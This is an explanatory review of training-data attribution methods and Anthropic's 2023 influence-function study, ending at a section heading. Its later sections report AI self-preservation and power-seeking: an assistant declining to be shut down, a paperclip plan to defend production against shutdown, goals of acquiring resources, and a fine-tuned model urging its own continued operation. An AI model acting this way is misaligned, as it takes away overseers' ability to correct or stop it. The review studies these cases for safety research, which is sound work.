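| Position of the 6 | Final θ | Actual effect of the 6 | Unrolling | Influence formula |
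|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Last | 4.06 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 0.48 |

When the 6 comes first, it raises θ by 3, but each of the next three steps halves that effect. Unrolling accounts for the halving and is exact here. The influence formula uses only the final θ and ranks the two cases in the wrong order.

An example's influence can change sign during training. Suppose the query is the number 2, and θ climbs from 0 to 3. More weight on the 6 improves the prediction of 2 while θ is below 2, but makes it worse once θ has passed 2. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) develops a theoretical framework for such changes and studies them in a toy model and in language models, including while the language models were learning induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text.

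Exact unrolling has to keep the parameters from every step, which takes far too much memory for a large model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, an approximation that needs less memory. It divides the run into segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature keep the same distribution throughout each one. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), SOURCE also treats gradients and curvature as independent within a segment. The long product over training steps then reduces to a formula much like an influence function for each segment. SOURCE computes these with EK-FAC and chains them together. Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints per run.

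The segments can match the stages of training, which is useful for language models. An influence function computed on pretraining and fine-tuning data together assumes that the final model is optimal for both, which is false if fine-tuning made the model forget some of its pretraining. Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods did on tasks including image classification and language modeling, especially for models that hadn't converged or had trained in stages. To compute the LDS, they retrained on each of 100 data subsets per task between 5 and 100 times, which took far more computing than running SOURCE.

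### Differentiating through the run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the unrolled derivative exactly. It fixes the seed and the data order and gives every training example a weight of 1. The final measurement f then depends only on those weights, and each example's score is the derivative of f with respect to that example's weight.

MAGIC computes these derivatives by starting from the gradient of f at the final parameters and working backward through training. At each step, it calculates how the weights of that step's examples affected f, then carries the gradient back to the previous step. An example's score is the sum of its contributions across all steps. The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is minus the sum of their scores.

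Going backward through training requires the model's state at every step, in reverse order. The REPLAY algorithm saves only some of these states and rebuilds the others by rerunning training from the nearest earlier checkpoint. *GUILD* (2026) describes this process and uses MAGIC to estimate how each robot demonstration affects performance on a new task. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, scoring the training data for one query took 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model.

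In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) retested MAGIC with 300 retrained models for each removal fraction. The table shows the LDS from both papers after random removals.

| Model and training data | Source | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.96 | – |
| Gemma-2B, instruction data (LoRA) | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.97 | – |
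| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, short stories | Chen and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and with influence functions based on EK-FAC. These earlier methods scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. The comparison somewhat disadvantages TRAK, which predicts the average over seeds, because the test uses a single seed. But MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes almost exactly, whereas the other two methods were off by orders of magnitude.

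The near-perfect result on short stories comes from fine-tuning on only 2,048 passages, starting from the same pretrained model each time. Such a short run probably changes the weights too little for the curvature to matter much.

MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, which many standard training setups don't do. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

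Each query normally needs its own replay. Explaining 300 harmful answers separately therefore takes 300 replays, but explaining their average log-probability takes only one, because the average is a single number. Chen and colleagues tried to use fewer replays by running them on a few weighted combinations of queries and estimating the individual scores from the results. With 50 replays for 500 queries, their method, SPELL, reached an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the short stories, far below MAGIC's scores.

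Results for their other method, MAGE, show that the LDS can miss an important kind of accuracy. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, MAGE recovered the full table of influence scores with a relative error of 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL, yet SPELL had the higher LDS (0.45 against 0.34). The two measures disagree because the LDS counts every query equally, whereas the table's error depends mostly on the queries with the largest influences.

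### What a high LDS shows

MAGIC's score of 0.97 on Gemma-2B applies to one seed and one data order. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people often want attribution for a single run, since someone asking why a model misbehaved is asking about that specific model. However, a developer who plans to train a new model without certain documents may well use another seed. That developer could average MAGIC's predictions over several seeds, but each seed needs its own training run and replay.

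The score also depends on how much data is removed. MAGIC extrapolates along a straight line from the full dataset, and its accuracy falls as the share of data removed approaches 20 percent.

Deleting the top-ranked examples is a much harsher test than deleting the same number of random ones, because positive and negative influences mostly cancel out in a random group. If the scores of 50,000 examples follow a normal distribution around zero, deleting the top 1 percent has a predicted effect about 60 times as large as the typical effect of deleting a random 1 percent. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC only on random removals, so effects this large are far outside the range they tested. The datamodels experiments included targeted removals, but only for image classifiers.

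The LDS results for MAGIC all take f to be the loss on a query, but an investigator usually wants to know how often a model flatters or threatens people. Measuring that rate requires sampling answers and judging them, and the rate has no usable gradient. Gradient-based methods therefore need a substitute, such as the log-probability of one bad answer. Li and colleagues point out that a poor substitute can lead to poor attribution even when the method estimates the substitute accurately. Datamodels need no gradient and could be fitted to the rate directly, but this would require many training runs.

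### Recovering influence from subsets

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) tried to get the benefits of datamodels without training the many models they require. STRIDE keeps the original model fixed and assigns each training example to 10 of 1,000 overlapping subsets. For each subset, it learns a small operator that uses the model's internal activations to shift its predictions. Each operator is trained to improve predictions on its own subset's text, with a penalty for changing predictions on other text. A further term encourages the operators' effects to be additive.

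To explain a query, STRIDE applies all 1,000 operators in turn and records how much each one lowers the loss. It then looks for a small set of training examples that would account for these measurements. This is compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a long list of numbers from relatively few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. If about 50 of 11.4 million training examples mattered, the theory suggests that STRIDE would need roughly 600 subsets, up to a constant factor.

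The mathematical guarantee of recovery holds only if the measurements reflect the true effects of the data. Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as imitating retraining, but train them without using any retrained models. An operator that better predicts a subset's text may not behave like a model trained on that subset, or show what would happen without that subset.

STRIDE's LDS was between 0.16 and 0.18 on the pretraining data of four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The best rival scored slightly lower, 0.14 to 0.16, on the three smaller models and was too slow to run on the largest. On that model, comparing texts with a general-purpose embedding model scored 0.13. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3 percent of the variation (0.17 squared).

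Another test took one training step on the top-ranked examples and compared its effect on the query with that of a step on random examples. The differences in average log-probability per token were small, between −0.0125 and +0.0055. By Dagli and colleagues' formula, a negative value means that the top-ranked examples raised the query's probability less than the random ones did, but they read the negative values as a success.

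STRIDE did better on some fine-tuning data, with an LDS of 0.40 on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. That test used only five subsets, as in the worked example above. Averaging over 500 queries doesn't fully make up for having so few subsets, because all the queries share them.

In one of the paper's examples, a model completed the words "When humans try to shut me down, I will" by refusing to be shut down. STRIDE ranked advice to federal contractors about a government shutdown as the most influential text. Similar wording could explain that match, and only retraining without such texts could show whether they contributed to the answer.

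### Do these methods still avoid retraining?

SOURCE and STRIDE require no retraining, except to check them. TRAK needs a few extra trained models for its best results. Datamodels require retraining on a huge scale, although one set of runs can then be used for any number of queries. MAGIC never trains on altered data, but it needs the original code, data order and starting point, and it reruns much of the training.

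The DPO stage of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model took 286 GPU-hours. MAGIC would need roughly 860 to 1,430 GPU-hours to trace one query to that stage's data. Retraining once without a suspect group and once without randomly chosen examples, as a baseline, would take at most 572 GPU-hours, but it would test only that group. MAGIC scores every example at once, including groups that nobody suspected. Tracing the same query to the pretraining data would take MAGIC 700,000 GPU-hours or more.

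Gemma-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, is the largest language model in these studies for which attributions were clearly checked by retraining. STRIDE's pretraining tests used models of up to 1.38 billion parameters, but it is unclear how Dagli and colleagues obtained the reference results. Training the largest of these models on 256 subsets, each with 30 percent of the data, would mean processing about 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take roughly 11 months on the single H100 processor they list. They describe direct checks by retraining as feasible in their small image and tabular experiments. The Gemma-2B test covered only fine-tuning with LoRA, so it doesn't show how well MAGIC would trace a behavior to pretraining data.

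## Anthropic's 2023 study: influence functions on models of up to 52 billion parameters

In August 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way was an image model with 300 million parameters. The team wanted to learn how large models generalize, particularly whether a model's answer copies a few training passages or combines ideas from many.

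The influence formula requires multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix and computing a gradient for every training text in the search. Both steps take too much computation at this scale.

### EK-FAC, step by step

Earlier researchers usually approximated the inverse with LiSSA, an algorithm that refines an estimate in small steps. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate estimate can take thousands of steps, and the process must be repeated for each query. EK-FAC builds a compact approximation of the curvature once per model and reuses it for every query.

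The researchers approximate a matrix called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which also appears in the formula for the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a language model, G can be estimated from gradients alone. The researchers sample a next token from the model's predictions and compute the gradient of that token's log-probability. G is the average outer product of this gradient with itself over many texts.

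EK-FAC first assumes that parameters in different layers have no joint curvature. G then breaks up into one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.

The next step compresses each block. Take a layer whose weight matrix turns M inputs into P outputs. Let a be the list of inputs on some token, and let s be the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights contains every product of an entry of a with an entry of s, so the curvature block is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the left matrix with that entry times the whole right matrix. EK-FAC assumes that a and s are statistically independent, which allows it to average the two parts separately:

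G (one layer) ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ssᵀ

Most of the saving comes from using A and S in place of a layer's full curvature block. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has a million rows and a million columns, or a trillion entries. A and S have a million entries each.

| Stored for a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix | Entries | Memory at 4 bytes per entry |
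|---|---|---|
| Full curvature block | 1,000,000,000,000 | 4 terabytes |
| The factors A and S | 2,000,000 | 8 megabytes |
| EK-FAC's eigenvectors and eigenvalues | 3,000,000 | 12 megabytes |

The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so the full block takes about 10¹⁸ operations and the two factors together take about 2 × 10⁹.

EK-FAC then computes the eigenvectors of A and S. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Each eigenvector of A ⊗ S is the product of an eigenvector of A and one of S, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. K-FAC, an older method, stops here and uses these products of eigenvalues as the curvature.

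The products can be wrong because a and s are not independent. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with a = 2 and s = 1 on half of the tokens, and a = 1 and s = 2 on the other half. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is 4. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s² and gets 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Without damping, every influence through that weight would be 36 percent too small.

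EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) corrects this by refitting the eigenvalues. It keeps K-FAC's directions, projects the sampled gradients onto each one, and uses the average squared length of the projection as the new eigenvalue. In the single-weight example this gives exactly 4. The refit matters especially for language models, because the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens. If the tokens' gradients were all identical, the curvature would be 512 times larger than if they were unrelated, since the texts in this study were 512 tokens long. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if the tokens were unrelated, then refitted the eigenvalues using each text's full summed gradient.

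The last step is to add the damping constant λ to every eigenvalue. They set λ for each layer to a tenth of its average eigenvalue. To apply the inverse to a gradient, arrange the gradient as a matrix V with the same shape as the layer's weights, and let the columns of Q_A and Q_S be the eigenvectors of A and S. Then:

1. Rotate V into the eigenvector directions: V′ = Q_Sᵀ V Q_A.
2. Divide each entry of V′ by its own refitted eigenvalue plus λ.
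3. Rotate the result back, by multiplying by Q_S on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right.

This takes four matrix multiplications and some division, so a new query adds little computation. For the 52-billion-parameter model, even the factors took too much memory, so the researchers also split each one into two blocks and ignored the connections between them. On the 810-million-parameter model, this split changed the influence scores only slightly.

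### How much accuracy the shortcuts lose

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each shortcut reduced attribution accuracy on small networks that classified 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 times on random halves of the data and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS). More accurate curvature estimates generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian and G did best, followed by G with separate layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Skipping the eigenvalue refit accounted for 35 to 70 percent of K-FAC's total error, depending on the network's size and training time. The refit can't correct the directions, which became less accurate in deeper networks.

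It is less clear that the refit helps in language models. Sindlinger and colleagues found that it didn't clearly improve results for their GPT-2-type models, so they used plain K-FAC. Some curvature correction was still worthwhile, as K-FAC recovered the removed sentences best for all four grammatical patterns they tested, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method. Other researchers still use EK-FAC, including to score groups of examples in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026).

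### Searching the training data

Once the inverse takes little compute, the remaining work is calculating the gradients of the training texts. Doing this for every text in the corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model, and a simple implementation would repeat it for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work.

TF-IDF filtering is a keyword search that here uses a variant of BM25. It picks the 10,000 training sequences that best match the words of the query, and the influence calculation runs only on those. The filter removes text that expresses the same idea in different words, so it misses the kind of generalization the researchers most wanted to find.

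Query batching avoids the filter by using one pass through the training data for many queries. This works because a training sequence's gradient doesn't depend on the query, but the computer must hold all the query gradients in memory. Each is normally as large as the part of the model under study, so the researchers multiplied each layer's query gradient by the inverse curvature and stored a rank-32 approximation of the result. This approximation is a sum of 32 matrices, each of which can be stored as one column and one row of numbers. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, it takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million, and the saving is greater for larger layers. The compression let hundreds of queries share a single pass. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the compressed gradients gave almost the same influence scores as the full ones.

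Even so, the team could search only a fraction of the corpus. For most of their results, they scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. To judge whether this was enough, they extrapolated from the scores they had to estimate how many random sequences they would need to find ten as influential as the top ten from the keyword search. For most queries, the estimate was about 5 million.

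### The check against the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues compared their influence estimates with the PBRF, the trained model's local response to extra weight on one example. They tested small networks on two regression datasets and three image datasets, along with the 810-million-parameter language model. In each test they computed the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the PBRF values for 500 random training points. They averaged the results over ten test points for each small dataset and over five queries for the language model. One query was the completion of a sentence about how inflation is measured, and another was an assistant's refusal to be shut down.

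On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated better with the PBRF than plain gradient products did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and, for several queries, orders of magnitude faster. The paper shows the correlations in a bar chart without stating their values.

This check has several limitations. For the language model, the PBRF was itself approximated with many optimization steps. The check did not cover the three larger models. The 500 points were also chosen at random, while the paper's main findings concern the most influential sequences out of millions. A random sample of 500 has only about a 5 percent chance of including any sequence from the top 0.01 percent.

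Grosse and colleagues did not retrain any language model with examples removed. They thought this would take too much compute and that leave-one-out retraining was a poor match for what influence functions estimate. They acknowledge that they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training effects they ultimately care about. Their validation therefore shows that EK-FAC calculates roughly what it is meant to, at least up to 810 million parameters, but not that removing the top-ranked documents would change a model's behavior. In Ilyas and Engstrom's later retraining test on Gemma-2B, EK-FAC scores did no better than guessing.

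### A few strong influences and many weak ones

For most queries, the highest influence scores roughly followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure because it leaves out negative influences.

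But no single sequence had much influence. On their scale, a score of 1 means adding one copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole response by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. They plotted the top scores for eight queries on the largest model. None reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, an increase in probability of about 10 percent. A typical response is so improbable in advance that explaining it would take many such increases. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary for general readers, concludes that the model does not appear to be reciting individual training examples.

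The method can detect when a model recites training text. The researchers ran six queries in which the model completed a famous passage, such as the Gettysburg Address or the first line of *Anna Karenina*, and the most influential sequences always contained the passage. For ordinary answers from the assistant, they found no clear case of a copied sentence, even with the keyword search, which should be good at finding one.

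If thousands of sequences each contribute a little to a behavior, deleting the ten most influential will probably have no measurable effect. Deleting thousands might work, but then the errors from adding up individual scores become a problem.

### More abstract matches in larger models

The top-ranked sequences also changed with model size. For the smallest model, they usually shared words with the query and little else, while for the largest, they more often shared its subject or method.

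One query was a school math problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. For the 810-million-parameter model, an influential sequence came from a lawsuit about an elevator accident, in which the "clips" were metal fasteners. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence solved a trigonometry problem, and the second worked out an average number of friends step by step. Another query was a program that searches a sorted list, with its variables renamed to single letters to hide its purpose. An influential sequence for the smaller model repeated the letters A, B and C, while one for the larger model was the same search algorithm in a different programming language.

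The researchers also ran a more systematic test using translation. For each model, they found the ten English sequences that most influenced two English queries. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same sequences again. After translation, the influence nearly disappeared in the smallest model, but it was steadily stronger in larger models. This test doesn't require anyone to judge whether two texts are related.

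The individual examples are weaker evidence, because the researchers selected them. They marked a sequence as spurious, and usually left it out, when almost all its influence came from a few tokens, though they didn't know whether such sequences were errors or real influences. For the small model's clips query, they skipped five sequences that only repeated tokens such as "add". Some of the sequences they showed for the large model ranked second or third. They also paid crowdworkers to read the top sequences for seven queries. The workers judged most of them relevant, but this is evidence only that the sequences resemble the queries.

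Model size mattered less for simple factual queries. Even for the smallest model, the 100 most influential sequences often contained the fact in question. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues later used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a factual answer among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, an influence score is the sum of one contribution from each layer. Averaged over 50 queries, the contributions were spread almost evenly through the largest model. Influence on memorized quotations and simple facts came mostly from the upper layers, near the output, while influence on math, code and translation came mostly from the middle layers. When the researchers counted only the middle layers, the top sequences were usually the most abstract. For the query about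 inflation, whose answer is "the Consumer Price Index", the top middle-layer sequence did not contain that phrase but was about other economic indicators. Many earlier studies used only the final layer to save computation, and would probably have missed matches like this.

### Word order

One query paired the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with the completion "George Washington". The most influential sequences all contained both the name and a phrase like "first President of the United States". Grosse and colleagues noticed that, oddly, the phrase consistently came before the name.

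They investigated by writing training sequences of their own. An influence function can score a text that was never in the training data, because the formula only needs the text's gradient. To rule out anything the models already knew, they invented a fact: "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." They then scored different versions of the sentence by their influence on completing it with the name:

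- Rewording the sentence preserved most of its influence, as long as the name still came last.
- Removing the name reduced the influence to almost nothing.
- Putting the name first ("Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia") reduced it sharply.
- With the name first, removing the rest of the sentence made almost no further difference.

The last result shows that the small influence remaining after the reversal came from the words "Zorald Pfaff" alone. Training on the name makes it slightly more likely in any context. The link between the name and the office contributed essentially nothing. An invented chemical fact gave the same pattern.

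The order of the languages also mattered for translation from English to Mandarin. Most of the 100 most influential sequences for one such query had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages reduced the influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print in full, the influence fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence was unrelated to translation.

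The researchers suggest a mechanism. A model's lower layers begin processing the words it has already read, while its upper layers form the detailed prediction of the next word. Training on "the first President was George Washington" therefore changes how the lower layers represent the office and how the upper layers predict the name. Training on the reversed sentence changes how the lower layers represent the name and how the upper layers predict the office. Since the layers don't share weights, what the model learns from one order doesn't carry over to the other.

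However, the researchers warned that full training might still teach a model to reverse a fact through a process that a local estimate can't capture.

### Fine-tuning experiments on the same pattern

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this independently in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning language models on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always gave the name first, and another set of 30 always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A third set gave its facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that facts are reversible.

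The researchers then asked the models about the first two sets in both directions, using wordings that had not appeared in training. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

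The first row's 50 percent is partly due to the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether models had learned anything about the reverse direction, even if they didn't get the answer exactly right. They compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the dataset, using four sizes of GPT-3 and three training runs of each. They found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less likely on average. More data and different training settings did not help. The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure was in what they learned from training.

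Berglund and colleagues discuss Grosse and colleagues' work and say their own experiment confirms a closely related prediction. They also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found the same failure in models trained from scratch on synthetic text, which shows that it isn't limited to fine-tuning.

Influence functions and actual training therefore both indicated that learning a fact in one order does not teach it in the other. This agreement is good evidence that influence scores can reveal a real pattern in how models generalize. It also partly addresses the worry about full training, since training on thousands of examples did not produce the reversal either.

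But the experiments show much less than a retraining test would. They used different models, and they added new facts instead of removing documents that an influence function had ranked highly. They also tested a pattern that covers a whole class of documents, so a method could correctly assign no influence to reversed sentences and still rank the remaining documents wrongly.

Later experiments showed that the pattern depends on how the model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, compared with 0 percent for Llama, which only predicts the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to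 reversed questions. Both results fit Grosse and colleagues' explanation that the problem comes from always predicting what follows.

### Limits of the study

The influence calculation covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. It treated the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed, so the scores omit any influence that runs through attention. MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier work had located factual knowledge in them.

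Grosse and colleagues also expected to miss changes that need several layers to develop together, such as the formation of induction heads, the attention components that carry out induction. G treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters, so it can't represent such changes. The search also covered only part of the corpus, so there were probably sequences more influential than any the team found. Outsiders can't look for them because the models and their training data are private.

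For research on misbehavior, the most important limit is that all four models were only pretrained. Many of the queries were answers from a larger, fine-tuned chat assistant. The scores can therefore suggest why a model could produce a response before fine-tuning, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave that response rather than another. Grosse and colleagues expected fine-tuning to be harder to analyze. Many parameter settings can fit a small fine-tuning dataset equally well, and the one training reaches depends on the optimizer and on what the model learned in pretraining.

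## The assistant that asked not to be shut down

The best-known query in the 2023 study came from an early Anthropic assistant. A user told it that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant declined, saying it enjoyed living and learning and wanted to continue for as long as possible. Grosse and colleagues then searched for the pretraining texts that most increased the probability of this answer. In a talk about the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) explained that such an answer matters even though the model could not prevent a shutdown, because whatever a model writes affects the rest of its reasoning and could later affect its actions.

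### The highest-scoring texts

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked text was a scene from the novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. A spaceship's crew is about to leave the computer Hal behind, and one of them, his hand near a cutoff switch, thinks Hal is lonely. In the passage that Grosse and colleagues print, Hal says only that he is sorry the crew can't stay and asks for their reasons, although the paper describes him as pleading with them to stay.

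The table lists the model's top ten texts, with the most obvious link between each one and the assistant's answer.

| Training text | Link to the answer |
|---|---|
| The crew prepares to leave Hal | An AI with humanlike feelings |
| A man near death in a desert faces a snake | Survival |
| Geometric shapes discuss a one-dimensional world | None obvious |
| A political post attacks a report on jihadists | The words "the continuation of" |
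| A chatbot's scripted replies, such as that it has no fear | An AI discussing feelings |
| Aliens decide whether humans may "continue existing" | Survival, and a shared phrase |
| A household AI locks its owner in and freezes his bank cards | An AI that defies a human |
| A buyer fails to pay a dealership for a truck | None obvious |
| Internet users talk to a machine from space | An AI, and its "continued function" |
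| An argument that nobody must donate bone marrow | The words "do not consent" |

Six of the top ten concern AI or survival, two share little more than a phrase with the answer, and two have no obvious connection. The chatbot script is an awkward case because a model that imitated it would deny having feelings. An account of chronic illness, written as a quarrel between parts of the body, is often cited alongside the Hal and desert scenes, but it came from a separate keyword search and is not in the top ten.

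The top ten training passages for the 810-million-parameter model all share phrases such as "continue existing" or "as long as" with the answer, but have little else in common with it. They include a history of the Episcopal Church in America, a report on an Israeli coalition government and spam comments about cannabis oil.

The two lists differ greatly, but interpreting such texts is partly a matter of judgment. In a smaller search of 100,000 sequences, the small model's top text was a talk about the 300 Spartans, who knew they were going to their deaths. Grosse and colleagues point to the shared phrase "as long as possible". If the same text had topped the large model's list, readers could easily have seen a survival theme in it. The study's crowdworkers did not review the texts for either the shutdown or the paperclips query.

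### Paperclips and other roles

In the paperclips query, a user asked for a plan to make many paperclips and suggested thinking "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent". The assistant proposed building a massive automated factory, defending it against attempts to stop production, and continuing until resources ran out. The plan follows a well-known thought experiment in which an AI consumes everything in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal.

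The small model's top text was mostly the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. The large model's top five included three essays, on a game about turning the universe into paperclips, on why an AI with almost any goal would seek power, and on how a machine might hide its abilities to protect itself. The other two were a philosophical argument that people may be living in a simulation and an interview about using technology to abolish suffering. According to Grosse, the top 20 were all things like posts on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, and a large fraction discussed the paperclip thought experiment.

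In another query, the assistant said its goal was to become superintelligent, acquire resources and defend itself against threats. For the small model, one influential text was about hacking Minecraft servers and described a game in which players gather resources and fend off hostile players. For the large model, one was an article about a robot that is sent to fetch coffee and disables its off switch because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were turned off.

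Writing about AI safety also ranked highly when the assistant behaved well. One user proposed that the assistant's "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules trade favors, so that the assistant would sometimes give slightly harmful answers. The assistant rejected the idea as dangerous. Three of the large model's top six texts for that answer were about the safety or goals of AI. Such writing evidently helps a model talk about AI, but a high score doesn't show that the writing makes the model behave worse in general.

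### Imitation or planning

Grosse and colleagues consider a range of explanations for these answers. At one extreme, the model combines phrases from its training data without regard to their meaning. At the other, it simulates a character in great psychological detail, or plans how to achieve the character's goals. In between, it may have learned how certain kinds of agents tend to behave without understanding why.

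A model could resist shutdown as a result of planning, without copying a story. *SurvAIval* (2026), which measures self-preservation in AI agents, cites a 2021 proof that, when shutdown is final, avoiding it is the best policy on average for most possible goals. A capable planner might therefore avoid shutdown to achieve some other goal.

Removing or rewriting stories about AI in the training data might help if the model is imitating them, but it might do little if the model reasons its way to self-preservation. *SurvAIval* points out that even a model that is only playing a character with a survival instinct can do real harm once it can use tools.

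Grosse and colleagues favor imitation at a high level of abstraction as the explanation. They argue that the top-ranked texts mostly show or describe similar behavior. If the model had been planning, they would have expected texts about complex plans to rank highly too, but they saw none. Imitation is also the simpler explanation. They call this "weak evidence" against planning and say that they can't rule planning out. They omit that caution from the list of findings at the start of their paper, where they write that the results suggest imitation "rather than sophisticated planning".

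Their evidence against simple copying is much better. Anthropic explains that if the model were splicing passages together, the influential texts should contain nearly identical thoughts, but the researchers found no near-identical sentences for these role-playing answers. They also included the shutdown query in their translation test. Grosse reports that for the largest model, the English texts influenced the Korean and Turkish answers as strongly as the English original, so shared English phrases such as "do not consent" can't fully explain the scores.

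### The wrong model and a single answer

As with the study's other assistant queries, the scores come from smaller, pretrained models and can't show why the fine-tuned assistant gave this answer rather than another. Because the highest-scoring texts changed so much with model size, Grosse and colleagues are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the assistant.

Fine-tuning could easily have mattered more than any novel. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites earlier work in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is fine-tuning based on people's ratings of answers. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which models were fine-tuned on examples that argue for the model's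 continued operation. In a test scenario about a system migration, one of these models kept recommending that it stay available, even though the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. Grosse expects that if language models ever start scheming against people, the cause will probably be an unintended consequence of fine-tuning.

Another problem is that the query measures the log-probability of one exact 58-word answer. A training text can increase that log-probability by making a phrase like "as long as possible" more likely, without making the assistant less willing to shut down. A better measure would be the difference between the log-probability of the answer that declines and that of a similarly worded answer that consents. A text that scored 0.08 on both answers would then score zero. This measure would still cover only one conversation, whereas some later methods score training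 data against a general concept.

The search also covered only a sample of the training data, so the Hal scene is only the most influential text in that sample. The highest scores for this query followed a power law with a tail so heavy that its standard deviation is infinite, so a search ten times as large would probably find a top score a few times higher.

### Would planning put different texts at the top?

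The argument against planning depends on the assumption that planning would put texts about complex plans at the top of the list. This is doubtful, because a model that can plan probably learned to do so from an enormous range of material, including code, recipes, chess games and project proposals, each of which would contribute a little to many answers. The texts that stand out for this answer would still be those about AI, shutdown and survival, because a model that plans also needs to know what situation it is in. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the influence of planning could be spread over so many examples that none rises to the top.

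Planning ability might also have emerged through several layers developing together. Influence functions miss this kind of change, so they could give low scores to the texts responsible.

Some of the top texts explain goal-directed reasoning. The coffee article explains why the robot's task gives it a reason to preserve itself, and the essay on power-seeking AI makes the same argument for any goal. The researchers treat such texts as descriptions that a model can imitate, but a model could also learn the reasoning from them and apply it.

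Invented numbers illustrate how much depends on this assumption. Suppose someone gives planning a 10 percent chance, and thinks a list without complex plans would appear 95 percent of the time if the model is imitating and 80 percent of the time if it is planning. Seeing such a list lowers the chance of planning only to 8.6 percent. If a planning model would produce such a list just 10 percent of the time, the chance would fall to 1.2 percent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, for example by computing influence scores for a model known to plan. Until someone does, the top texts give little help in deciding between the two explanations.

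### Better evidence for imitation

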